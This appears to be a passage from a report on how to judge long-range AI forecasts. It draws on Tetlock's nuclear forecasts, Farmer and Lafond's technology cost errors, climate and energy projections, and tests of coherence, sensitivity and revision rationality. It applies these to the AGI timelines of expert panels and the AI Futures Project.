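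Only 6% of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016, so this tests the survey method more than individual people. Alexander suspects that respondents partly choose a delay that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. The surveys were six years apart, and the typical median date moved three years later, about halfway between what a fixed date and a fixed delay would produce. A group that always answers "in about seven years" will look prescient when something happens to take seven years, but the same habit will fail the next time.

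One remedy is to compare each forecaster with a mechanical rule that leans the same way, such as "always answer with the panel's 80th percentile". Someone who beats that rule knows more than that progress will be fast. Another is to include questions on which a constant lean scores badly, such as SWE-bench Verified in 2025, where the bullish forecast was too high. The AI Digest survey included some questions where high forecasts did well and some where they did badly, which may be why people who expected advanced AI early and people who expected it late scored about equally well.

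### Records that run for decades

Very few long-range forecasts can be scored. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, found it hard to learn much from the available ones. Many were too vague, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others were precise, but the data needed to check them was missing or contradictory. Most gave no probabilities, so a reader can't tell a confident error from a cautious guess. Most also lacked a simple baseline to show whether the question was hard. Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study of old forecasts, which ran into several of the same problems.

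The superforecasters earned their reputation on forecasts with much shorter lead times. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified them, were due in one to six months. Muehlhauser reports that superforecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as they were 125 days before, while ordinary forecasters at 375 days did little better than chance. This is encouraging for forecasts a year ahead. He thinks it is compatible with a slow decline in accuracy at longer lead times, which the data don't cover.

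Better evidence became available when the deadlines passed on forecasts that Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. He had asked specialists and well-educated generalists for the probability that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The figures below, from their reply to commentators, give the chance that a forecaster put a higher probability on a case where the change occurred than on one where it didn't, which would be 0.5 for someone guessing.

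| Subject and group | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

This is the best available support for using a short-run record. The group that was ahead at five years was further ahead at 25, and accuracy fell fastest on the subject where specialists had no advantage to begin with. Pakistan, North Korea and India did declare themselves nuclear powers. On average, specialists had given them a 71% to 75% chance of doing so over 25 years, while generalists had given them 51% to 54%.

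The study was small, though, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and those three countries supplied every positive outcome on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a "sporting chance". They required that between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years, so forecasters had both precedents to learn from and obvious candidates to watch. AGI has no precedents, and AI capabilities change quickly. AI may be harder to forecast even at short lead times. Alexander reports that forecasts on the site Metaculus improved on a simple statistical rule by 0.88 points for AI questions, compared with 1.25 for all questions, though the particular AI questions asked may have been harder.

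In 1997 Tetlock also asked about nuclear war, which resembles AGI more closely because none had occurred since 1945. The specialists with the better record put the probability of one within 25 years at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. For 100 years, the figures were 40% and 42%. Knowing who had forecast better therefore did not narrow the long-range estimate, much as in the 2022 tournament.

A single event could also have reversed the ranking. On the nuclear war questions, the specialists' average Brier score was 0.01 and the others' was 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the scores would have been 0.85 and 0.73, with the specialists doing worse because they had been more confident that there wouldn't be one. Similarly, AI forecasters who have done well by expecting trends to continue could score badly if a trend breaks, as could those who have done well by expecting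 acceleration if progress slows.

### Reading a median of 2050

In the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the top tenth of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median year as 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

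Those years assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers, but they show that the panel expects AGI later than "experts expect AGI in 2050" implies.

Track records can't help much in choosing between superforecasters and specialists, since their median forecasts are only three years apart. Superforecasters also don't always predict slower progress. In 2022 they gave AI progress much lower odds than specialists did, but in 2026 they expected an 80% task horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

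The panel's past misses give some reason to expect AGI earlier than its median forecast, but they are a poor guide to how much earlier. AI took only weeks to reach the score that the experts forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro in 2030. Shrinking the 24 years to 2050 in the same proportion would put AGI within months, but five programming problems are too little evidence for that conclusion. It is more sensible to assume that the panel made Todd's mistake and forecast a pace halfway between the old and new trends. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown about 1.9 times as fast since 2024 as before, so the halfway pace is 1.45 times the old one. Progress at the full 1.9 times would cover the same distance in 18 years instead of 24, putting AGI at about 2044.

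The panel may still make that mistake. Todd says he had corrected it by the end of 2025, but the experts' answers on METR's task horizon suggest that many of them had not. Their medians imply that the 80% task horizon would double about every seven months until it reached 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. It would then take until 2030 to reach eight hours, a doubling time of over three years. METR's estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 was a little over four months. METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had closed.

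The panel underestimated how fast the task horizon would grow, but its AGI date is not necessarily too late by the same proportion. The definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, including work that no benchmark measures, and none of the panel's forecasts about such work have resolved. Even a six-year correction is small compared with the 26 years between the experts' 25% and 75% dates. The panel's past errors are grounds for moving the median from 2050 to the mid-2040s, but moving it to the early 2030s would require other evidence.

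## What can longer records in other fields tell us?

Nobody can yet check a ten-year forecast of METR's task horizon, but the outcomes of some ten-year forecasts of transistor costs, global temperature and American energy use are known. AI forecasters can pool many old forecasts from such fields, measure how fast the errors grew with lead time, and allow for errors of the same size in their own forecasts. This works only if AI progress resembles the older cases closely enough.

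### Error rates from 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly unit costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and polystyrene. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Many of the records have only 15 or 20 points, too few to test a long-range method on one technology, so they pooled the forecast errors from all 53.

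The paper uses hindcasting, which this report calls walk-forward validation with a sliding window. At each origin, the method calculated the average yearly change from the latest six years of costs and projected it forward. Doing this from every possible origin, at every lead time up to 20 years, produced 6,391 forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond assume that each technology follows a random walk with drift,

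*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ,

where *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the steady yearly change), and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*, the technology's volatility. A shock in this model is permanent. If costs jump one year, the next year's change starts from the new level, whereas a fitted trend line assumes that costs will return to the line.

The forecast error then has two sources. Over a lead time of τ years, τ new shocks accumulate, each with variance *K*², which adds τ*K*². The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from *m* past changes, and an average of *m* changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*. Extending that average over τ years multiplies its error by τ and its variance by τ². The total variance is

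*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

Six years of costs give five past changes, so *m* is 5. The last column below uses a *K* of 0.15, the volatility of solar panel prices.

| Lead time | From new shocks, τ | From the estimated drift, τ²/5 | Total | Typical error in the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Factor of 1.2 |
| 5 years | 5 | 5 | 10 | Factor of 1.6 |
| 10 years | 10 | 20 | 30 | Factor of 2.3 |
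| 20 years | 20 | 80 | 100 | Factor of 4.5 |

At five years, the two sources contribute equally to the variance. At 20 years, four-fifths of it comes from not knowing the drift, so a longer record helps most with long-range forecasts. Using 16 past changes instead of five would cut the total variance at 20 years from 100 to 45. In the real data, the errors shrank roughly this way as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window, which suggests that the drifts were fairly stable.

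The actual errors grew with lead time about as the formula predicts, but they were larger. This is partly because a forecaster has to estimate *K* from the same five changes, which doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated volatility. Even with that correction, the predicted squared errors were only about half the observed ones. Farmer and Lafond closed the gap by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next year. They chose the strength of this carryover to match the observed errors, so the match in overall size is not a test. But a single value of it fitted lead times from one to 20 years, which is good evidence that the formula has the right shape.

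These errors already include the effects of trend breaks, because several of the technologies had clear breaks and Farmer and Lafond did not remove them. An interval based on the pooled errors therefore allows for breaks as large and as frequent as those in the 53 records.

The 6,391 forecasts provide only limited evidence about long-range accuracy. By the record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, only nine technologies have enough data for even one 20-year forecast, and American milk, with 79 years of prices, supplies a fifth of all the forecasts. Weighting every technology equally did not change the results much. Farmer and Lafond also used hindsight in choosing the technologies. They dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. The pooled errors therefore probably understate how far off forecasts would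 be for a technology whose future is still unknown.

Checking the forecasts against a second trend method would have exposed few of the mistakes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares predicting costs from time with Wright's law, which predicts them from cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' predictions were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

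### Does AI belong in this group?

METR's January estimate of a 131-day doubling time is equivalent to a drift of 1.93 a year in the logarithm of the task horizon. The fastest of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing, had a drift of 0.84. Only four others, all computer or electronic hardware, had drifts above 0.12, and 39 of the 53 are chemicals or metals. A fast-moving technology therefore has only about five relevant cases for comparison.

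Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this relationship, and extending them to AI's pace gives a *K* of about 0.8 or 1.5. For a forecast made five years ahead from five past changes, the typical error would be between 3.7 and 6.8 doublings, or 16 to 29 months early or late, when the trend predicts about 14 doublings. Forecasters who give a much narrower range five years ahead need a reason to think AI is more predictable than older technologies were.

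The error rate borrowed from other fields can be roughly checked against one AI forecast. Malo and colleagues fitted a line to the task horizons of 2023 and 2024, and later models exceeded it by a median factor of 3.6. At the doubling time that METR had published by early 2025, the same two curves give a typical error of a factor of 2.0 to 3.2 for a forecast one year ahead from two years of data. The miss was therefore between one and two standard deviations. A forecaster using this error rate at the end of 2024 would have been somewhat surprised but not badly wrong. A single miss can't show that the borrowed rate holds at five years.

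There are also reasons to doubt that AI belongs in the group. Farmer and Lafond studied costs because they had the data and could compare them across technologies, whereas the task horizon measures what a system can do. They also warn that it is hard to find units that keep their meaning. Their example is television sets, which improved greatly while the data recorded only their price. METR's changing task sets pose the same problem. The AI series most like a unit cost is the computation needed to match AlexNet, which fell at about the same rate as the cost of transistors. It would fit the group well, but the rerun of Bio Anchors showed that it was a poor guide to progress in leading language models.

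The most serious difference is feedback, because AI might do most of the research that improves it, and none of the 53 technologies did. The formula assumes a constant drift. If the drift changes by a random amount each year, those changes add variance that grows roughly with the cube of the lead time. Extending the lead time from five years to 20 then multiplies that part of the variance by 64, whereas the total variance under the original formula grows by a factor of ten. Farmer and Lafond found no strong sign of such growth in their data, but they cite studies in which computers improved superexponentially over long periods. They suggest that a steady exponential may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

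The error rate borrowed from other fields is best treated as a minimum. A forecast range based on it would be wide enough if AI is no more unusual than earlier technologies, but feedback could make the true range much wider, mostly by extending it toward earlier dates.

### Wrong inputs and wrong physics

Climate scientists can test a model even when its assumptions about the future turn out to be wrong. A projection of global warming combines an assumption about future emissions, which depend on politics and economics, with a model of how the climate responds, which is mostly physics. If the projected temperature is wrong, the error could come from either part.

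To separate them, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with what happened afterward, up to 2017. They first compared the projected and observed temperatures over time. Then they compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. They expressed this as

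*F*₂ₓ × Δ*T*/Δ*F*,

where Δ*T* is the warming, Δ*F* is the change in forcing from human activity, and *F*₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. Suppose a model projects 1.0°C of warming from 2.0 units of forcing, but the world gets 0.8°C from 1.6 units. The projected temperature is too high by a quarter, yet both ratios are 0.5, so the model's physics passes.

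Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed temperatures, and 14 were consistent once Hausfather and colleagues accounted for the forcing. They also gave each projection a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect match and below zero for a projection worse than assuming no change.

| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
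| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Hansen's Scenario B, which featured in testimony to Congress, projected about 54% too much warming. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, which accounts for around half of the excess, and the rest is within the margin of error. Mitchell's projection matched the temperature record almost perfectly because two errors cancelled. It made the climate too sensitive, and it left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. Anyone scoring only the temperatures would have ranked Mitchell's model far above Hansen's.

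The average skill score was 0.69 on both tests, so the rise from ten to 14 may be partly due to wider error margins, since estimates of past forcing are uncertain. The record is still impressive for frozen forecasts with lead times of up to 40 years. RealClimate (2019) concluded that this record should raise confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". Hausfather and colleagues left a projection from 2007 out of their main analysis because ten years was too short to say much about it.

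### Is there an AI mechanism to test?

A similar test for AI would replace a forecast's assumed inputs with the actual ones and check how much capability each unit of input produced. The grading of *AI 2027* came close to this when it found that computation had kept pace with the scenario while most signs of capability lagged. But the test is informative only if someone can measure the input separately from the result. Climate scientists can calculate the forcing from carbon dioxide without using temperature records. Effective compute doesn't meet this standard, because researchers infer its software component from how well AI systems perform. If the ratio of capability to effective compute were stable, that would be partly a result of how effective compute is defined.

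Physical computation avoids the circularity, but it is only loosely related to capability. In Pimpale and colleagues' backtest, a model's release date usually predicted benchmark scores better than computation did. Scaling laws, the best-established relationships in the field, relate pretraining loss to the amounts of computation and data used in training. They could support a conditional test of loss but not of automated research, because two models with nearly the same loss can differ widely in capability.

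The feedback from automated research is even further from being testable in this way. Laboratory experiments showed that carbon dioxide absorbs heat long before anyone made a climate projection. Nobody has a comparable independent measurement of how much faster AI would improve with ten times as much research labour. Modellers estimate that number from judgment and from the same short record their models are meant to explain.

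Even in climate science, a successful test supports a model only under conditions like those tested. Hausfather and colleagues' ratio assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, which holds when forcing changes gradually. The ratio worked poorly for Hansen's Scenario C, in which forcing stopped rising after 2000. Similarly, if a model of AI progress passed a conditional test while people did most of the research, that would not show that the model still worked once AI systems took over the research.

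### American energy use in 2000

Energy forecasting gives a less encouraging example. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) looked back at forecasts of US energy use in 2000. Actual use was 103 exajoules, at the very bottom of the range in a government review of dozens of forecasts from the 1970s.

| Forecast | Published | Energy use in 2000, exajoules |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium projection | 1963 | 141 |
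| Dupree and West | 1972 | 201 |
| Dupree, revised | 1975 | 172 |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 |

Dupree and West assumed that energy use would grow 3.6% a year, about the rate of the previous two decades. Energy use had also tracked economic output closely for decades. Their method would probably have scored well in a walk-forward test in 1972, at any lead time the record allowed. Then the oil embargo of 1973 raised prices, the country began to use energy more efficiently, and growth in energy use averaged little more than 1% a year over the next 28 years.

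Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast failed the kind of test that Hansen's passed. They made it after the embargo, and their forecast of energy use in 2000 was more than 60% too high. The oil and electricity prices they assumed for that year were about right, so the error must lie elsewhere in the model. Craig and colleagues cite later work by Sanstad and others, who found that models of this kind gave the right answer only with prices several times higher than the real ones. Sanstad and his co-authors blame the models' inability to represent how technology responds to events.

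Two forecasts that looked good were right partly by luck. The 1963 study's forecast for 1980 was almost exactly right because it underestimated growth before the embargo and overestimated it afterward. Its forecast for 2000 was 37% too high. Amory Lovins, who argued in 1976 for efficiency and renewable energy, got the total for 2000 nearly right. But he expected energy use to be falling by then, when it was rising, and he expected no nuclear power, which supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity. He was trying to show what was possible, which is easier than predicting correctly.

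More elaborate models did not solve the problem. Craig and colleagues describe a multimillion-dollar international study. Will Keepin, a visiting scientist, reproduced its results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of its main assumptions. He concluded that the projections were opinion rather than scientific analysis. AI forecasts that depend heavily on one or two parameters set by judgment, such as *d*, are open to the same criticism, though their developers publish those parameters and let readers change them.

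Craig and colleagues use four conditions, from James Hodges and James Dewar, that must be met before people can have high confidence in a model. The situation must be observable, its structure must stay the same over time, that structure must also stay the same when conditions outside the model change, and there must be plenty of accurate data. Satellite orbits meet all four. Long-range energy use fails the second and third. Automated AI research fails the same two more clearly, because the forecast is that its structure will change as AI systems replace the people who do the research.

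AI forecasters have one advantage over energy forecasters. Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003) complained in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* that energy forecasters rarely re-examined their old work. The developers of the main AI timelines models have re-examined theirs within a year or two of publishing and have corrected the models as a result.

### Confirmation by degrees

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, meaning prove it true. Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where nothing outside can interfere. A model of groundwater or climate depends on measurements that are never complete and on assumptions that may stop holding.

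The difficulty remains even when a prediction is correct. Oreskes and colleagues imagine an author who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. Finding the author at home doesn't prove that it is raining, because there are other reasons to stay in. Similarly, several different models can produce the same correct output, and two errors in one model can cancel, as they did in Mitchell's. Successful predictions can *confirm* a model by degrees. The more of them there are, and the more varied the conditions, the more probable it is that the model has no serious flaw.

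Oreskes and colleagues also object to a practice that Arnott and colleagues rule out in finance: checking a model on held-back data, adjusting it when it fails, and still calling it verified. The results can be poor. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater models that researchers re-examined years later, and none had predicted the future accurately. The modellers had tuned several of them on records too short to show the full range of natural conditions, and a seven-year AI record has the same weakness.

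*Model Evaluation* (2020) argues that even "confirming the model" is the wrong goal. Nearly every model contains simplifications that its builders know to be false, so there is no point in asking whether it is true. The useful question is whether it is adequate for a stated purpose, given who will use it, how, and in what circumstances. Climate scientists already work this way. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they gave some recent models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but did not do so when estimating certain other variables.

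A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the task horizon may be adequate for deciding how soon to repeat a safety evaluation but useless for predicting when an Automated Coder will arrive. Success at the first purpose is indirect evidence about the second, and *Model Evaluation* explains why such evidence can be weak. Engineers who want to predict how radioactive material would spread from a reactor among hills can test their model on releases over flat ground, but a good result there is only weak evidence that the model works among hills.

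When no test can show that a model is adequate for prediction, *Model Evaluation* suggests asking whether it is adequate for an easier purpose, such as showing that an outcome is possible. *AI 2027* could meet that standard even if its dates are wrong. But its stated goal was predictive accuracy, and if forecasters can switch to an easier purpose after a miss, no outcome will count against them. Forecasters therefore have to record the model's purpose, and the score that would show it had failed, before the result is known.

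## What can be asked of a forecast before any outcome arrives?

Before the outcome is known, readers can still check whether a forecast's probabilities are consistent with one another, which inputs drive it, and how the forecaster has revised it. These checks can expose a bad forecast, but passing them doesn't show that a forecast is good, because a forecaster can be consistent and open and still be wrong.

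### Coherence

An event can't be more probable than another event it depends on. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave probabilities from 35% to 65% that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. AI research is one of those tasks, so whoever gave 65% must give at least 65% to a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving by the same date.

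Probabilities for successive dates must also be consistent with each other. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the rule Davidson used for AGI, that the chance of no AGI over several years is the product of each year's chance of no AGI, given none before. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance in each of the next five years, if it hasn't arrived earlier, must give 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, for the whole period.

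The table uses the same rule to convert the dates in the Automated Coder forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026 into yearly chances. The last two columns give the average chance per year that the Automated Coder arrives, if it has not already.

| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Yearly chance, 10% to 50% date | Yearly chance, 50% to 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
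| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 51% | 49% |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 25% | 7% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 20% | 4% |

All three forecasts are coherent, but they contain different assumptions about what a delay would mean. Kokotajlo's yearly chance hardly changes. Lifland's falls to a fifth of its earlier level, so if 2030 begins without an Automated Coder, he will conclude that there is a serious obstacle. That may well be sensible, but a reader who saw only the medians would not know that the two forecasters disagreed about it.

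It is easy to miss the mistake of adding up the medians of separate stages. Suppose the median wait for an Automated Coder is five years, the median wait from there to superintelligence is another five, and the chance per year of completing each stage is constant. The median total wait is about 12 years, not ten, because long delays in either stage pull it later.

A coherence check can't detect a forecast that is consistently wrong. Someone who gave every AI milestone a 1% chance by 2100 would pass.

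### Sensitivity

A forecaster can also publish a range for each input and show how much the forecast changes across that range. The AI Futures Project's speed-up method is simple enough to check by hand, and with Kokotajlo's median inputs it puts an Automated Coder 21 months away. The table changes one input at a time, using other values that the project mentions.

| Input changed | Kokotajlo's median | Other value | Months to an Automated Coder |
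|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed-up of engineers | 2 | 1.04 | 44 |
| Present speed-up of engineers | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time of the speed-up minus one | 5 months | 3.5 months | 15 |
| Speed-up required | 20 | 32 | 25 |

The present speed-up is the input that matters most, but changing one input at a time can mislead when the inputs are linked. The faster doubling time comes from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up. If the true speed-up today were only 1.04, those surveys would be badly wrong, and we would have little reason to trust the growth rate derived from them.

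Sensitivity analysis also leaves out whatever the forecaster adds after running the model. Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder sooner than Lifland does, and in the AI Futures Project's notes on why, Lifland guesses that their biggest difference outside the model is "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents is heading.

It also would not reveal a mistake in the model's structure. The AI Futures Project's August update explains that Lifland sets his forecasts later than the model's to allow for unknown errors. He was glad to have done this in 2025, when he forecast the superhuman coder for 2030 and the model's forecast was December 2028. By November 2026 he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced system, to arrive in 2027. The model did have unknown errors, but it now seems that he adjusted for them in the wrong direction.

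The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs. They disclose one exception, Lifland, who saw the simplified model's output before he set his inputs. Anyone who sees the results can reach a date they already believe by adjusting several uncertain inputs a little, and each input will still look reasonable.

### Predictable revisions

Economists often forecast the same event repeatedly, for example by estimating next year's growth every quarter. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a test for such fixed-event forecasts that uses only the revisions. In its simplest form, the tester fits

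*R*ₜ = *a* + *bR*ₜ₋₁ + error,

where *R*ₜ is the latest revision and *R*ₜ₋₁ is the one before. Both *a* and *b* should be zero. If a cut in the forecast usually leads to another cut, the forecaster could have made both at once.

A positive *b* is typical of a forecaster who reacts too slowly. If each revision moves the forecast only halfway to the right answer, each is half the size of the one before, and *b* is 0.5. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 and found that forecasters responded slowly to shocks and avoided large, rapid changes.

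Noise has the opposite effect, because a random rise tends to reverse. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* found that a rise one day tended to be followed by a fall the next, across about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Its author suspects noise, and the pattern was weaker on questions with more predictions. A forecaster who is both slow and noisy could therefore have a *b* near zero and pass the test.

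### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test of whether a forecaster revises probabilities rationally. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecaster's probability *p*, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at even odds and zero at certainty. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A forecaster who keeps revising *p* without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise.

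The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability goes from *p* to *q*, then

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

Rational forecasters can't expect their next probability to be higher or lower than the present one, or they would already have changed it. The average of *p* − *q* is therefore zero, and so is the average of the right-hand side.

Suppose someone's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.3 and then to 0.6. The movement is 0.2² + 0.3², or 0.13, while uncertainty falls only from 0.25 to 0.24. The movement is 13 times the fall in uncertainty, but for a rational forecaster the two have to be equal only on average over all the paths the forecast might have taken. At 0.3, the forecaster may have been waiting for a report that was equally likely to send them to 0.6 or to zero. Either move would add 0.09 to the movement. Uncertainty would rise by 0.03 in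 the first case and fall by 0.21 in the second, for an average fall of 0.09. The forecaster would then have been rational, but an observer who saw only the move to 0.6 couldn't tell.

It takes far more movement to conclude from one path that a forecaster is irrational. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the answer has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.07, and they think the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. When testers pool many paths, they recommend a total movement of at least 3.

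A long run of revisions in one direction can also be rational. In one of their examples, a politician wins only by avoiding a gaffe for three weeks, with an even chance of one each week. If there is no gaffe, the probability of winning rises from 12.5% to 25%, then 50%, then 100%. Forecasts that an event will happen by a deadline often do the reverse, falling a little each month that it doesn't happen and jumping if it does.

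The test can find real faults when applied to a large dataset. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts by more than 3,000 people of nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty, and people whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to have the same problem on others. The two quantities were nearly equal on the betting exchange Betfair after Augenblick and Rabin filtered out rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

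### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published enough dated forecasts to show what these tests would need. The medians below come from its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and the 2026 updates. AGI here means Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a much higher bar than an Automated Coder, so only dates in the same column are comparable.

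| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Lifland, Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
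| August 2026 | | | November 2027 | January 2030 |

For a Superhuman AI Researcher, Kokotajlo's median in August was the end of 2028, and in November all the forecasters thought 2027 likely.

In January 2026, several newspapers wrongly compared 2027, the year that the group had considered *most likely* in April 2025, with new *median* dates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had already been 2028 in April 2025, so the comparison overstated his change of mind by about a year.

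Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later four times in a row in 2025 and early 2026, then moved earlier. This resembles the slow adjustment that Nordhaus found, but a median date can move later without the forecaster having made a mistake. If an event has the same chance of happening every month, the median wait stays the same, so the median date moves one year later for each year in which the event doesn't happen. That accounts for about one year of his shift of roughly three and a half years during 2025. The size of the rest is uncertain because the dates are rounded, and "2028" could mean any month of that year.

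A handful of revisions is too few to estimate *b* reliably. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) suggests pooling revisions across events when there are only a few for each, but pooling AI forecasters would add little because they react to the same news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* reports that, of the forecasters it tracked, only Todd moved to an earlier date in 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

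The question also changed in August, when the forecasters decided that their dates would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then they had been unclear about this, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite of what their supplementary materials implied. A change in their dates from April to August might therefore reflect new evidence, the new assumption, or both.

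The movement test doesn't work on these medians. Augenblick and Rabin show that a series of expected values can swing wildly and still be rational if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough, and median dates also lack a fixed scale. The test needs the probability of one event by one date, such as an Automated Coder by the end of 2028. The project's website keeps the full distributions behind its recent forecasts, so an outsider could read off such a probability at each update. But if every quarterly update moved it by ten percentage points, each would add 0.01 to the movement, and the total would take 75 years to reach 3. Fifty unrelated questions updated in the same way would reach it in 18 months. To get a meaningful result from this test soon, forecasters need to update many separate probabilities regularly, most of them on other subjects.

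### Scoring people against one another

Some methods reward forecasters before the outcome is known, or when it never will be. One is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend for existential risk. Skilled forecasters in one group predict the median answer of another group they have no contact with, and each is scored on how close their prediction is to that median. If both groups are skilled and trying to find the truth, a forecaster's best guess at the other group's answer should be close to their own best estimate of the outcome.

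This scoring method rewards forecasters for hiding what they know when they think the other group is wrong. Suppose a forecaster believes the right probability is 30% but expects the others to answer 10%. If the penalty is the squared gap between the forecaster's answer and theirs, the expected penalty for answering 30% is about 0.04 higher than for answering 10%. Groups can also converge, without communicating, on something other than the truth, such as a well-known published date.

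Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum tries to protect minority opinions. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. An answer scores

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean, and people earn a further reward for predicting the shares accurately. Suppose 30% of researchers answer that AI will do all AI research by 2035, but the average prediction was that 20% would. That answer scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, while the opposite answer scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. The minority earns more because its view was more common than people had expected.

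People who answer honestly can expect to score well because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who expects early automation will usually think that view is more common than a sceptic does, and so will expect the group to underestimate how common it is. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy if everyone else answers honestly, the group is large, and its members start from the same prior.

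However, an honest answer can be mistaken. If a persuasive but false argument has just spread among researchers, the view it supports may also be surprisingly common, and will then get a high score from the formula. Both methods are more useful for finding out what informed people believe than for deciding which of them is right.

### Early signs fixed in advance

A better test of rival forecasts is an event that will soon either happen or not, and to which they give different probabilities. The forecasters also have to state beforehand how each result would change their long-range estimates, and those changes have to be coherent. If someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and a warning sign with a 30% chance of appearing would raise that to 34%, then its absence has to lower it to 14%, so that the probability-weighted average is still 20%.

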